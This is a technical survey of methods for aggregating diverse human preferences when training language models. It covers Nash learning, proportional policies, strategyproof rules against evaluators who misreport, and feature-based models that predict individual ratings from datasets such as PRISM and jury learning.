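If utilities are linear in a response's features, the sign estimator estimates the direction of the average preference with an error that shrinks like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of choices. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes a thousand times more data. According to Aouad and colleagues, the best previous estimators of comparable generality had errors that shrink like n^(−1/d) for d features. With 15 features, the same improvement would take 10^15 times more data.

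Aouad and colleagues also tested the method without imposing symmetry, using choices by "digital twins", simulated people calibrated to real ones. The method reduced the angle between the estimated and the true average preference from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8% of comparisons. The gain is useful for such a small change to the training code, but an error of 41° is still large.

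A defender of averaged ratings can reply that symmetry rules out the case that matters most, a minority with strong preferences against a majority with weak ones. In the four-response example, 51% of people gain 2 points from A over C and 49% lose 8. The sign estimator ranks A above C, although A's mean is 2.9 points lower. The estimator also doesn't help much in training ψ. If applied to each group of similar people, it would find the direction of the group's preferences but not their strength, which W needs to weigh groups against each other.

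### Lotteries and Nash learning

When majorities form a cycle, as in the earlier example with p, q and r, any single score per response must contradict at least one majority. Suppose that 40% of people rank three responses pqr, 35% rank them qrp and 25% rank them rpq. The majorities are 65% for p over q, 75% for q over r and 60% for r over p.

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other response or lottery beats on average. Here it picks p with probability 50%, q with 20% and r with 30%. Against p, for example, the lottery loses by 30 points when it picks q and wins by 20 points when it picks r. These cancel out on average because 0.2 × 30 = 0.3 × 20. The same holds against q and r. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea and Peter Fishburn developed it systematically.

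Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to predict P(y over y′), the probability that people prefer response y to response y′, instead of giving each response a score. Two policies then play a game in which the winner is the one whose response people are more likely to prefer. The goal is to find the policy that does best against its strongest rival, usually by training the policy against versions of itself. A KL penalty discourages both policies from moving away from the starting model.

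This method is a strong option when a developer has only anonymous choices. Its worst-case distortion is about η/2, the best possible for any method that gets one comparison per person. Gölz and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds under a KL limit, for any starting model and any way of sampling the comparisons. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect a maximal lottery, although adding near-copies can.

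But a maximal lottery randomises when majorities form a cycle, not to share answers between a majority and a minority. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it, so in the four-response example it always gives A, which 49% of people rate at 0. The η/2 limit no longer covers every method when each person makes two or more comparisons. Gölz and colleagues extend it only to rules that satisfy a relaxed version of a standard voting criterion, so a method that uses how one person's answers relate to each other might do better.

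### Answers in proportion to first choices

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each response to appear roughly as often as people rank it first. Pairwise data don't reveal these shares, but they limit them. If only 49% of people prefer C to A, at most 49% can rank C first. For each response y_k, the method finds the lowest share u_k that it gets in any comparison and sets

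π(y_k) = u_k / (u_1 + … + u_M),

where M is the number of responses. In the example, the limits are 51% for A, 49% for B, 49% for C and 0 for D, which everyone ranks below C. The policy gives A 34% of the time and B and C 33% each.

Kim and colleagues prove that each response gets at least 1/(u_1 + … + u_M) times the share of people who rank it first, here 67%. With only two responses, the limits add up to 1 and the policy matches the shares exactly, so a 51–49 split produces a 51–49 mix of answers. Without a KL penalty, both pooling and Nash learning would always give the more popular answer, and a two-point shift in opinion would reverse the policy completely.

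On film rankings by 1,297 people, pooling beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, compared with 77% for Nash learning and 60% for the proportional method. The proportional method gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while the other two gave no share to at least one group's favourite. Kim and colleagues offer a parameter that gradually moves the policy towards the majority winner. They also prove that no method can guarantee both proportionality and the choice of the majority winner.

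They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to compare the proportional method with direct preference optimisation, a common variant of RLHF that needs no separate reward model. The first test used invented preferences over ten colours and divided the probability the model gave each colour by that colour's share of first choices. The lowest of these ratios was zero with direct preference optimisation and 9% with the proportional method, but the proportional method's win rate against the original model was 62% instead of 86%. On ordinary instructions, with another language model supplying the comparisons, the proportional method raised the lowest ratio from 38% to 50% for styles of answer and from 13% to 14% for levels of expertise, and the two methods' win rates were nearly equal.

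Proportionality protects minorities but ignores how much people care, so it can miss a compromise that everyone rates highly. In the example, exact proportionality would give A 51% of the time and B 49%, for average ratings of 5.1 and 4.9 in the two groups, while always giving C would be worth 8 to everybody. The method of Kim and colleagues gives C a third of the time only because pairwise data can't exclude the possibility that many people rank it first. A developer with an accurate ψ could count first choices directly, and proportionality would then never give C. On questions of fact, proportionality would also give mistaken answers in proportion to how many people believe them.

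### What changes when individual ratings are available

The following table gives the average rating that each method achieves in the example, first with C and D rated 8 and 7, then with C and D rated 3 and 2.

| Method | Response | Average if C is rated 8 | Average if C is rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean rating | C, then A | 8 | 5.1 |
| Pooled reward | C | 8 | 3 |
| Sign estimator or maximal lottery | A | 5.1 | 5.1 |
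| Proportional method | A, B or C | 6.0 | 4.3 |

Only the method that uses ratings gets the best result in both cases. The η/2 limit reflects information missing from anonymous choices, so it isn't a reason to reject averaging when more information is available. Gölz and colleagues point out that enough repeated choices from one person would allow a distortion of 1. With such data from everyone, the same would hold for the whole population, because the unknown constants in people's scores don't affect how options rank by mean score.

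This result follows almost directly from the definition of distortion, which uses the mean as its standard. It also assumes that everyone's utilities share one scale and that everyone has the same η. Critics who think different people's ratings can't be compared should therefore reject distortion as a measure, which means they can't use the bounds to recommend lotteries over averages. Accepting the measure gives a reason to collect better information about individuals.

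RLCHF uses predicted ratings, so it falls somewhere in between. If features predicted preferences perfectly and on a common scale, the mean of the predictions would have a distortion of 1. If the features predicted nothing, ψ would be a pooled model, which has a worse guarantee than a maximal lottery. We can't tell from the bounds how accurate ψ must be for averaging to be the better choice. The bounds also apply only to mean utility, so they don't help a developer who prefers Nash or Rawlsian welfare.

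### Medians and evaluators who misreport

Ratings give evaluators more ways to manipulate the outcome. In the example from the first section, reporting 0 instead of an honest 3 lowered the mean but not the median. An evaluator whose honest rating is below the median can move it only by reporting a number above it, which pushes the result further from what that evaluator wants. If people only want a social rating close to their own, nobody can gain by misreporting their rating when the median is used. Economists call such a rule strategyproof. The median also requires only that rating levels be comparable between people, because applying the same increasing function to everybody's ratings doesn't change whose rating is in the middle.

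Ranking responses by their median rating may ignore the ratings of nearly half the population. If 51 people rate a response at 6 and 49 rate it at 0, its median is 6, so it ranks above a response that everyone rates at 5. Ranking by the mean would reverse the order, because the means are 3.06 and 5.

Because evaluators care about what the model writes rather than the social rating itself, even the median can reward exaggeration. Suppose you rate y1 at 6 and y2 at 5. Two others rate y1 at 3 and 8, and y2 at 7 and 9. With honest ratings, the medians are 6 for y1 and 7 for y2, so y2 wins. If you report 10 for y1, its median rises to 8 and y1 wins. Methods that don't use ratings can also be manipulated. In the four-response example, the 51% who prefer A could make A the Borda winner by pretending to prefer D to C.

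Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that evaluators who want to influence the final policy can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and the method of Zhong and colleagues for maximising mean welfare. Under Zhong and colleagues' method, one dishonest evaluator can reduce welfare from nearly its maximum to nearly zero. The evaluator steers the policy away from what everybody else wants by claiming to care strongly about a feature of responses that matters to nobody.

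Completely preventing strategic misreporting can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k evaluators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule either follows one fixed voter or chooses between two fixed options. Following one voter fails when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and choosing between two options fails when both are bad.

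Pessimistic Median of MLEs avoids this result by assuming that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known response features, and that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The method estimates each evaluator's weights from that evaluator's own choices and takes the median weight on each feature. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights that the data still allow. In effect, evaluators hold a majority vote on each feature. For example, if the median weight on brevity is positive, the best policy is as brief as possible, however large the weight is, so someone who already wants brevity gains nothing by exaggerating.

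With n comparisons per evaluator and d features, the most that an evaluator can gain by lying shrinks roughly like √(d/n), provided that the comparisons cover the possible policies well. The welfare shortfall is at most of order

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. More evaluators reduce the first term but increase the second. Going from 10 to 100 evaluators requires 100 times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second term the same. The independence assumption is also demanding, since a response can hardly be both very short and very detailed. And the median can lead to the best policy only if it has the same sign as the mean. If 30% of people give a feature a weight of 4 and 70% give it −1, the mean is 0.5 and the median is −1, however many evaluators take part.

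Wojtowicz and colleagues give strategyproof rules for choosing between two responses in their linear setting. One rule holds a separate vote on each query and counts only which response each person prefers. Another is the lottery described earlier, in which the model answers as a randomly drawn person would. The lottery can lose almost all achievable welfare when a small group cares strongly and everyone else mildly disagrees, but it lost only a limited share on data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They also show that pooled RLHF approaches a strategyproof vote as evaluators' error rate approaches zero, if training and deployment use the same queries. This result assumes that the model chooses each response with its fitted probability, so it doesn't cover further training that makes the model almost always choose a response that was only slightly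 favored.

### Charging evaluators for their influence

Park and colleagues let evaluators lie but make lying costly. Each evaluator states how probable each answer should be. One merging rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to sum to one. In their example, all evaluators but one want the first answer 20% of the time, and the last one wants it 60% of the time. Honest reports produce 33%. If the last evaluator claims to want about 87%, the result is the 60% they actually want, no matter how many others there are.

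Their remedy charges each evaluator for the dissatisfaction that their report causes to everyone else. If d measures the distance between what a person reports and the merged result, evaluator i pays

Σ_{j≠i} d(p_j, result) − min_p Σ_{j≠i} d(p_j, p).

The first term is how dissatisfied the others are with the result, and the second is how dissatisfied they would be with the best result for them alone. The merging rule minimises total distance. Reporting honestly is then each evaluator's best strategy, whatever the others report, and the result maximises total welfare as defined by d.

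The principle also works when three evaluators think a response deserves 3, 6 and 6, d is squared distance, and the result is the mean. If the first evaluator honestly reports 3, the mean is 5, their dissatisfaction is 4 and they pay 2, for a total of 6. If they report 0 instead, the mean falls to 4 and their dissatisfaction falls to 1, but their payment rises to 8, for a total of 9.

The dissenter pays 2 for an honest opinion, while each of the others pays 0.5. Such charges could drive away dissenters, whose views the developer needs. The guarantee also assumes that everyone trades dissatisfaction against the payment at the same fixed rate, so money again becomes a common unit for comparing people's dissatisfaction. Someone must also be able to collect the payments, and Park and colleagues suggest a government agency that taxes evaluators or a large AI company that adjusts their pay. Rules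 without payments avoid these problems.

### False reports in a model based on features

In RLCHF, a dishonest rating becomes training data for ψ, so it changes the predictions for everyone with similar features, whereas in a plain mean of evaluators' ratings it changes only one rating. Suppose that 10% of the population are rural pensioners, but only 3 of the 1,000 evaluators are, and that, for simplicity, ψ predicts the average rating of each group's evaluators. If one of the three pensioners reports 0 instead of 6, the prediction for every simulated rural pensioner falls by 2 points, and the mean social rating falls by 0.2. In a plain mean over the 1,000 evaluators, the same lie would lower the result by 0.006.

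Compared with a plain average, weighting groups by population share multiplies each evaluator's influence by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the evaluators, which here is 0.10/0.003, or about 33. This corrects for the group's under-representation, but it also multiplies the influence of any dishonest member by the same factor. If the social rating is instead the minimum across groups, the group's population share has no effect, and the social rating falls by the full 2 points if rural pensioners were already the worst off.

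Using the median as the welfare function doesn't prevent this. Suppose 45% of the simulated population rates a response at 3, another 45% rates it at 7, and the rural pensioners rate it at 5. The median is the pensioners' 5, which is the average of three honest ratings of 4, 5 and 6. If the third pensioner reports 9 instead of 6, the group's prediction and the median both rise to 6, which is what that person wanted. The median discourages lying only if each rating depends on one person's report, and here ψ has already averaged three. Training ψ to predict the group's median would keep the prediction at 5, but if ψ is a neural network that shares information between groups, the false report would still have some effect.

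That sharing also spreads a lie beyond the liar's own group. If ψ is linear in the features and fits the ratings of one response by least squares, changing evaluator i's rating by Δ changes the mean social rating by

f̄ᵀ (Σ_j f_j f_jᵀ)⁻¹ f_i · Δ,

where f̄ is the average feature vector in the sample that stands for the population. The inverse matrix is large in directions where the training data contain few evaluators, so people with rare combinations of features tend to have the most influence. A developer can calculate this number for every evaluator before collecting a single rating. For a neural network the same calculation is only approximate.

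Evaluators can also lie about their features. If a sign-in form asks for age and postcode, ten people could falsely claim to be rural pensioners, a group with three real members and 10% of the total weight. The ten would then control 10/13 of the group's weight, or about 7.7% of the mean. The median-based method of Kleine Buening and colleagues avoids both kinds of spillover by estimating each evaluator separately. But it needs many comparisons from each person, and it doesn't predict the ratings of people who never took part. Making those predictions is the main purpose of ψ.

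A simple safeguard is to limit each evaluator's influence. In the example, a limit of five times the average would reduce the rural pensioners' weight from 10% to 1.5%, so protecting against one liar would remove most of the group's representation. If 100 of the 1,000 evaluators were rural pensioners, the group could keep its full 10% weight without any member having more than average influence.

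## Tests of how well evaluator features predict individual ratings

Most people in the sample that represents the population never judged a response, so RLCHF needs an individual preference model that can predict ratings by people it wasn't trained on. Many published tests of such models measure an easier kind of prediction. In a new-response test, the training data include some of a person's ratings, and the model predicts the same person's ratings of other responses. In a new-person test, researchers hold back all the ratings by certain people but leave similar people in the training data. In a new-group test, they hold back a whole group, such as everyone from one country. Good results in a new-response test don't show that the model could have predicted those ratings from a person's age, religion or written opinion alone.

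New-person tests also differ in what information the model receives about the new person. Some researchers supply only facts such as age and gender, while others supply ten or more of the person's own judgements. RLCHF allows earlier judgements to be included in the feature vector, but the developer then has to collect them from everybody in the sample or invent them.

### Datasets that record who gave each judgement

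*PEARL* (2026) compares public preference datasets on four properties: a lasting identifier for each evaluator, facts about the evaluators, numerical ratings, and several responses to the same prompt. Only PRISM has all four. Its 1,500 participants from 75 countries completed a survey, described their values, and wrote two to five sentences on how an AI system should behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 ratings on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as numbers from 1 to 100.

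PRISM's samples from the UK and the US match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *PRISM-X* that the participants as a whole are disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking. The language models in PRISM date from 2023 and were told to answer in under 50 words, so the results may not carry over to long answers.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset with more people. Its 3,603 evaluators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked responses by their own opinion instead of an external rubric. Rankings can test whether a model predicts the order of a person's preferences, but not whether it predicts how high or low they would rate each response.

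Researchers often filter such data before a test, which makes accuracy figures hard to compare. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) keeps 723 PRISM participants. The filter drops people with fewer than five comparisons, prompts that leave little room for personal taste, and pairs on which automated judges mostly agree. Because the easy cases are gone, a pooled model should do worse on the remaining pairs than on the full data, which leaves a personalised model more room to improve on it.

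### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) showed early on that a model can predict individual evaluators' ratings and let a developer choose whose predictions count. Its dataset had 107,620 social media comments, and five people from a pool of 17,280 rated how toxic each comment was, from 0 to 4. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", evaluators disagreed 36% of the time.

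The model combines embeddings of the comment, the evaluator's groups (such as an age band or a political affiliation), and the individual evaluator. A language model trained on tweets computes the comment's embedding from its text. The group and individual embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them to help predict ratings. A network designed for recommender systems multiplies and mixes the embeddings, so that being religious, for instance, can matter for some comments and not for others.

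Gordon and colleagues trained versions of their model with less information to find out what each part contributes, and tested them on 5,000 comments that were not in the training data. They measured error as the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings.

| Information in the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.90 |
| Text and groups | 0.81 |
| Text, groups and individual identity | 0.61 |

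Including evaluators' groups reduces the error by 0.09, and including their identities reduces it by a further 0.20. Since someone who has never rated a comment has no trained individual embedding, the error of 0.81 without identity better indicates how well this model would do in RLCHF. Part of the gain from identity may also come from capturing evaluators' scoring habits. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which just adding a constant for each evaluator to a standard model's predictions made them far more accurate.

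A developer using jury learning specifies who should fill a jury's twelve seats, for example four Black women and two conservatives over 60. The system randomly draws 100 juries of matching evaluators from the dataset, predicts each evaluator's rating, and reports the median of the 100 jury means. One badly predicted evaluator rarely changes the median much, because that person sits on only some of the juries. Errors that affect most members of a group still change it, because they shift nearly every jury's mean in the same direction.

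Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries and analysed 16 of those juries. The moderators gave non-White people a share of jury seats 2.9 times their share of the dataset. For the selected jurors, the full model's average error was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the text-only model. The text-only model's error is higher here than in the table because the moderators chose more people whose ratings it predicts badly. For Black evaluators, for example, its error was 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the full model.

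The moderators' juries changed about 14% of classifications compared with the text-only model, mostly on comments that divide evaluators more than usual. This comparison changes both the composition of the jury and the model that makes the predictions. Isolating the effect of composition would require comparing the moderators' juries with juries that mirror the dataset, using the full model for both.

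The researchers tested aggregate labels on 550 comments with ten raters each. The mean of the ten predicted ratings was off by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.41 for the text-only model. If the individual errors of about 0.61 were independent, averaging ten of them would leave an error of about 0.19. The larger actual error suggests that some prediction errors are shared across many evaluators, though these comments may also be harder than the rest. Simulating more people doesn't reduce shared errors.

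All these results are for evaluators in the training data. If a group has too few evaluators, the jury learning interface rejects the request and prompts the developer to collect more data. ψ has no such safeguard, because it returns a number for any feature vector.

### Four kinds of features

The information that predicts a person best is also the hardest to obtain for a whole population.

| Feature | How it can enter ψ | What each simulated person requires |
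|---|---|---|
| Demographics | trained numbers for each category, or a sentence of text | a census record |
| Survey answers | the same | a survey of the population |
| Written opinion or value profile | text that a language model reads | a statement, or ratings from which to infer one |
| Learned embedding | numbers fitted to one person's choices | that person's choices |

The model of Bakker and colleagues used participants' own written opinions on a question. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, by Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), a language model instead writes a description of a person's values from some of that person's ratings. A second language model, the decoder, reads the description and a new item and predicts the probability of each possible rating. The paper compares these value profiles with demographics, raw past ratings, and no information about the person.

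They measured how much each representation helps by the average drop in the loss,

mean of [log P(rating | item, facts about the person) − log P(rating | item)].

If the decoder gives the actual ratings a probability of 0.60 without the facts and 0.66 with them, the facts' contribution is ln(0.66/0.60), or about 0.095. This measure increases when the actual ratings get a higher probability, even if the most likely rating stays the same. The researchers trained on half of the people and tested on the other half, with five random splits, so each test used people who were not in its training data.

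Past ratings helped prediction most, followed by value profiles and then demographics. The best profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the past ratings. All demographic facts together added little, except on OpinionQA, a survey of political opinions in the US, where party affiliation was highly informative. The past ratings in OpinionQA are themselves survey answers, so the result also shows that a person's answers to some survey questions predict their answers to others, but not that survey answers predict ratings of a chatbot.

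Sorensen and colleagues base these conclusions on four large datasets covering political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. The "evaluators" in the moral dataset are values and duties, not people. Their PRISM sample had only about 8,000 ratings from 1,400 people, and its results were too noisy to rank the representations with confidence. So the evidence for value profiles is good on several tasks that involve disagreement, but weak on the task RLCHF requires.

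Two other results from this work are useful for RLCHF. First, the decoder's probabilities were well calibrated, so ratings to which it gave a 70% chance occurred about 70% of the time. This makes it suitable for drawing a separate rating for each simulated person, the remedy described earlier. Second, a few profiles are sometimes enough. Sorting people into two groups, with one profile per group, kept 60% of the useful information on toxicity and 51% on political opinions. Eight groups did about as well as one profile per person. Hate speech was harder to reduce to a few groups.

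### Individual weights on shared reward features

A learned embedding doesn't require a description of the person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted sum of components that everyone shares, the structure that the first section suggested for making RLCHF more efficient. It fits each person's weights to that person's choices instead of computing them from f.

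A language model learns the shared components, called reward features, from comparisons by many identified evaluators. The developer doesn't specify what the features mean, but one might turn out to measure brevity and another warmth. To predict a new person's ratings, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights to a few of that person's choices. This is ordinary logistic regression, so any local optimum is also a global one.

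*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a similar model to represent potential members of a jury, but requires each person's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. Giving everyone the same total weight is another convention for putting people on a common scale. Because weights can't be negative, the model needs separate features for opposite tastes.

Barreto and colleagues call prediction for known people intra-user generalisation and prediction for new people inter-user generalisation. They prove a bound on how far a model's loss on the training data can differ from its loss on the population. With m evaluators and n comparisons from each, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

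(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(A/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

A is the average variance of the loss across one evaluator's comparisons, and B is the variance of the average loss between evaluators. Collecting more comparisons from each evaluator reduces only the term with A. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, A = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, then 100 evaluators with 100 comparisons each give a bound of 0.043. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 evaluators would lower it only to 0.042. But 10,000 evaluators with one comparison each, the same total number of comparisons, would lower it to 0.006.

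Collecting a few comparisons from each of many people gives a tighter bound, but it is not always the best way to collect data. The bound limits the gap between the training loss and the population loss, but both can still be high, and one comparison per person is far too little to fit that person's weights. The formula above applies to a model fixed in advance. A second version, for trained models, adds a term that grows slowly with the model's complexity. Both versions assume that the evaluators are drawn at random from the population, so they give no guarantee for groups missed in recruitment.

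The experiments used about 61,000 training examples from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of language model responses, with simulated users instead of human evaluators. The researchers defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each simulated user liked or disliked each property. Given ten choices from each of 500 new users, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Two large language models from 2024, with the same ten choices in their prompt, did no better than chance.

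Refitting the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each user's choices did no better than leaving it unchanged. This suggests that a developer can't personalize a finished pooled model just by adding weights for each user, because the model lacks the features on which people differ. However, the simulated users choose by a weighted sum of properties, which is the form that the model assumes.

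A second set of experiments replaced users with existing reward models, each trained on real people's preferences. The researchers removed examples on which two or fewer of these models disagreed with the majority, trained on the preferences of all but one model, and adapted to the remaining one with 50 examples. The reward-features model matched or beat the pooled baseline in most cases. Barreto and colleagues conjecture that the advantage would be larger with the people whose preferences were used to train those reward models.

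### Tests with PRISM participants

Kirk and colleagues tested a related method on real people. Two years after the original PRISM study, they re-recruited 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, and had them talk to four language models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The second was the same model further trained on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences. The third was trained on the same data but also used an embedding for each participant, built as a weighted mix of shared components. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt, either demographics alone or a summary that also drew on the person's statements and past choices.

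| Model | Chosen as best first response |
|---|---|
| Individual embedding | 31.8% |
| Pooled training | 28.5% |
| Generic | 22.0% |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% |

Most of the gain over the generic model came from training on PRISM. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the version with individual embeddings only 1.5 points higher than the pooled version. This test was on people whose past choices were known. New people would gain nothing from individual embeddings, because the method gives everyone without past choices the same generic embedding.

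Answer length may partly explain the poor result for descriptions. Models with a description in the prompt wrote shorter answers, and participants preferred longer ones. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the disadvantage in participants' choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that descriptions helped, but it doesn't show that they lack information about what people like. Even if a language model writes poor answers from a description, a trained ψ could still use that description to predict ratings well.

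Individual identity made a large difference in jury learning but a small one here, probably because the two studies measured different things. An evaluator who finds everything more toxic than others do gives consistently higher toxicity ratings, and an embedding can learn that quickly. But this habit doesn't affect which of four responses a person likes best. If this explanation is right, much of what a model learns about individuals is how they use the rating scale.

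One finding supports using written opinions as features. When participants saw what they had written two years earlier about how an AI system should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences. Such statements would not have to be collected again for every version of a model.

### How accurate a perfect model could be

People aren't always consistent, so even an ideal model would miss some of their choices. Participants in PRISM-X both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and their top-rated conversation was also their top-ranked one 68.8% of the time. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It averaged 0.57, so the ratings and rankings agreed on about 78% of pairs, ignoring ties.

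A model's accuracy could exceed such self-consistency, although researchers commonly treat it as a ceiling. Suppose each report matches a person's settled preference with probability q, independently of the other report. The two then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so an agreement of 78% implies a q of about 88%. A model that knew the settled preference would match a single report 88% of the time, because only the report could be wrong.

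For comparison, Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a pooled reward model on 1,113 people without using any evaluator features. The model, based on a 7-billion-parameter language model, reached 64.0% accuracy on PRISM pairs from 278 other people. The gap between 64% and 88% only roughly indicates the room for improvement, because one study used whole conversations and the other used single responses. Part of the gap is also unrelated to who is judging, since using the 7-billion-parameter model instead of one with half a billion parameters raised accuracy by about three points.

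RLCHF doesn't have to predict every person's rating correctly. If W is the mean, errors for individuals cancel out as long as they aren't mostly in one direction within a group. A feature that raises accuracy by only a few points can still change the social rating if it corrects the average for a group that the evaluators under-represent.

### Unusual opinions and missing groups

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of individual evaluators predict a person's ratings better the more that person agrees with others. The number of ratings a person contributed to the training data had no significant association with accuracy. The study is correlational, but a plausible explanation is that a model that borrows information from similar people has little to borrow for someone with rare views, so its predictions for that person shift towards the majority.

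This is a serious problem for RLCHF because reweighting the sample or taking a minimum is supposed to protect those people. Reporting accuracy separately for people who often disagree with the majority would reveal the problem, which an average over all evaluators hides.

Predictions for a group absent from the training data depend on how the features enter the model. If each country has its own trained embedding, a missing country's embedding stays at its random starting values, so its effect on predictions is arbitrary. If the model reads "a 60-year-old farmer from Laos" as text, it relies on what its language model learned about Laotian farmers from the internet, which nobody has checked with the farmers themselves. A value profile instead describes a person with phrases such as "puts family duty before personal freedom", without naming the country. The same phrase may also describe people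 in the training data, in which case the model can apply what it learned from them. This assumes that people who share a value also rate responses alike wherever they live.

Researchers could run a direct test on Community Alignment by training ψ on evaluators from four of its countries and predicting the ratings of those in the fifth, once with demographics and once with value profiles. The closest existing result comes from Barreto and colleagues, who left out one reward model at a time, each standing for a different group of people. But their model received 50 of the left-out group's choices before the test, whereas in RLCHF a group that recruitment missed has supplied none.

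### Correct comparisons and wrong ratings

Most of the accuracy figures above count how often a model puts two responses in the right order for a person. A model can be perfect by this measure and still give the wrong social rating. In this example, the predictions put both people's preferences in the right order:

| | Actual rating of y | Actual rating of y′ | Predicted rating of y | Predicted rating of y′ |
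|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Mean | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Minimum | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The mean, the minimum and the geometric mean all favour y on the actual ratings and y′ on the predicted ones. The model has underestimated how strongly the first person prefers y. Pairwise accuracy can't detect this error because it depends only on the order of each person's predicted ratings.

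Raj demonstrates this on PRISM. His method takes the output r of a pooled reward model and converts it into a rating for each person j by

rating = α_j·r + β_j,

where the slope α_j and the offset β_j come from that person's own earlier ratings. Because a few ratings give unreliable estimates, the method moves each estimate towards the population average, and moves it further the less data the person has supplied. With a single slope and offset for everybody, the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) was 25.5 points on the 100-point scale. With individual values it was 23.3, a reduction of 8.6%. Pairwise accuracy was 68.34% in both cases.

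Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, so most of the improvement came from predicting how high each person's ratings are overall. This overall level matters when individual rewards are combined using the minimum or the Nash product, but not when they are combined using the mean.

Demographics can't replace a person's own ratings here. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained the differences in slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and the offset remained significant after his correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. A ψ based only on demographics would therefore give nearly everyone the same scale. Individual adjustment began to help with about five ratings per person, and with around three it made predictions worse than no adjustment.

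This is a workshop paper by a single author. Its method reduced errors on PRISM with three reward models, but on another dataset it greatly increased them for two of four language models. The argument about accuracy doesn't depend on the method, because it follows from the arithmetic of order and size.

A better test of RLCHF would compare social ratings directly. Researchers could ask several hundred people who took no part in training to rate the same responses, apply W to their ratings, and compare the result with ϱ computed from their features alone. The test of ten-person averages in jury learning is similar, but it used known evaluators and covered only the mean. Sorensen and colleagues used simulated people to predict how much real evaluators would disagree about an item, which matters for any W that depends on how unequal the ratings are. Their predictions explained less than 20%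 of the variation in disagreement, but the actual disagreement was hard to measure with only about five evaluators per item.

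## Drawing feature vectors that represent the stakeholders

A trained ψ can predict ratings for any list of people, so a developer has to decide whose descriptions go on the list. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the legal term "standing" for having one's views counted. He argues that designers must decide who has standing before they combine any views. They can't avoid this choice by holding a vote, because somebody has to decide who votes. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

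### Users, everyone affected and people who can't answer

Users are the easiest population to reach, and the model writes its answers for them, but those answers also affect other people. If a landlord asks a chatbot how to evict a family, only the landlord is a user. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its occupants, who gain from speed while everybody else bears the pollution. He cites a study in which the choice of program changed such cars' energy efficiency by 13%.

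Counting everyone affected includes people who can't rate responses. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and Baum points out that leaving them out can bias the result. For instance, young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. He thinks parents can largely stand in for their children. Future generations are at greater risk, because people usually care less about events after their own lifetimes. Sampling in proportion to numbers doesn't help, because future people could vastly outnumber the living, and a sample of everyone who will ever live might then contain almost nobody alive today.

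Conitzer and colleagues suggest representatives for small children and animals. These representatives would have to rate responses on the group's behalf while the developer collects training data, and f would need an entry that marks such ratings. If a vector only gave an age of six, ψ would have to extrapolate from adults' ratings.

The right population may also depend on the prompt. A question about cycle lanes in Lyon concerns the city's residents more than people elsewhere. Conitzer and colleagues allow for this in their live-vote design, where the feature vectors represent the stakeholders for the particular prompt and its possible responses. But the developer then needs a rule that assigns a population to every prompt, and on a subject such as abortion law that rule could decide the outcome before anyone rates a response. Compensating people across prompts would also be harder if the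 population changed from one prompt to the next.

One broad population may be enough if W is the mean and ratings are comparable between people. People in Lima would rate all answers about Lyon's cycle lanes nearly the same, so they would hardly affect which answer has the highest mean. But if they used the whole scale for every subject, they would outweigh Lyon's residents.

Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to decide how much weight each group gets. Somebody still has to choose the council, so Baum's problem remains, but the developer would no longer set the weights alone.

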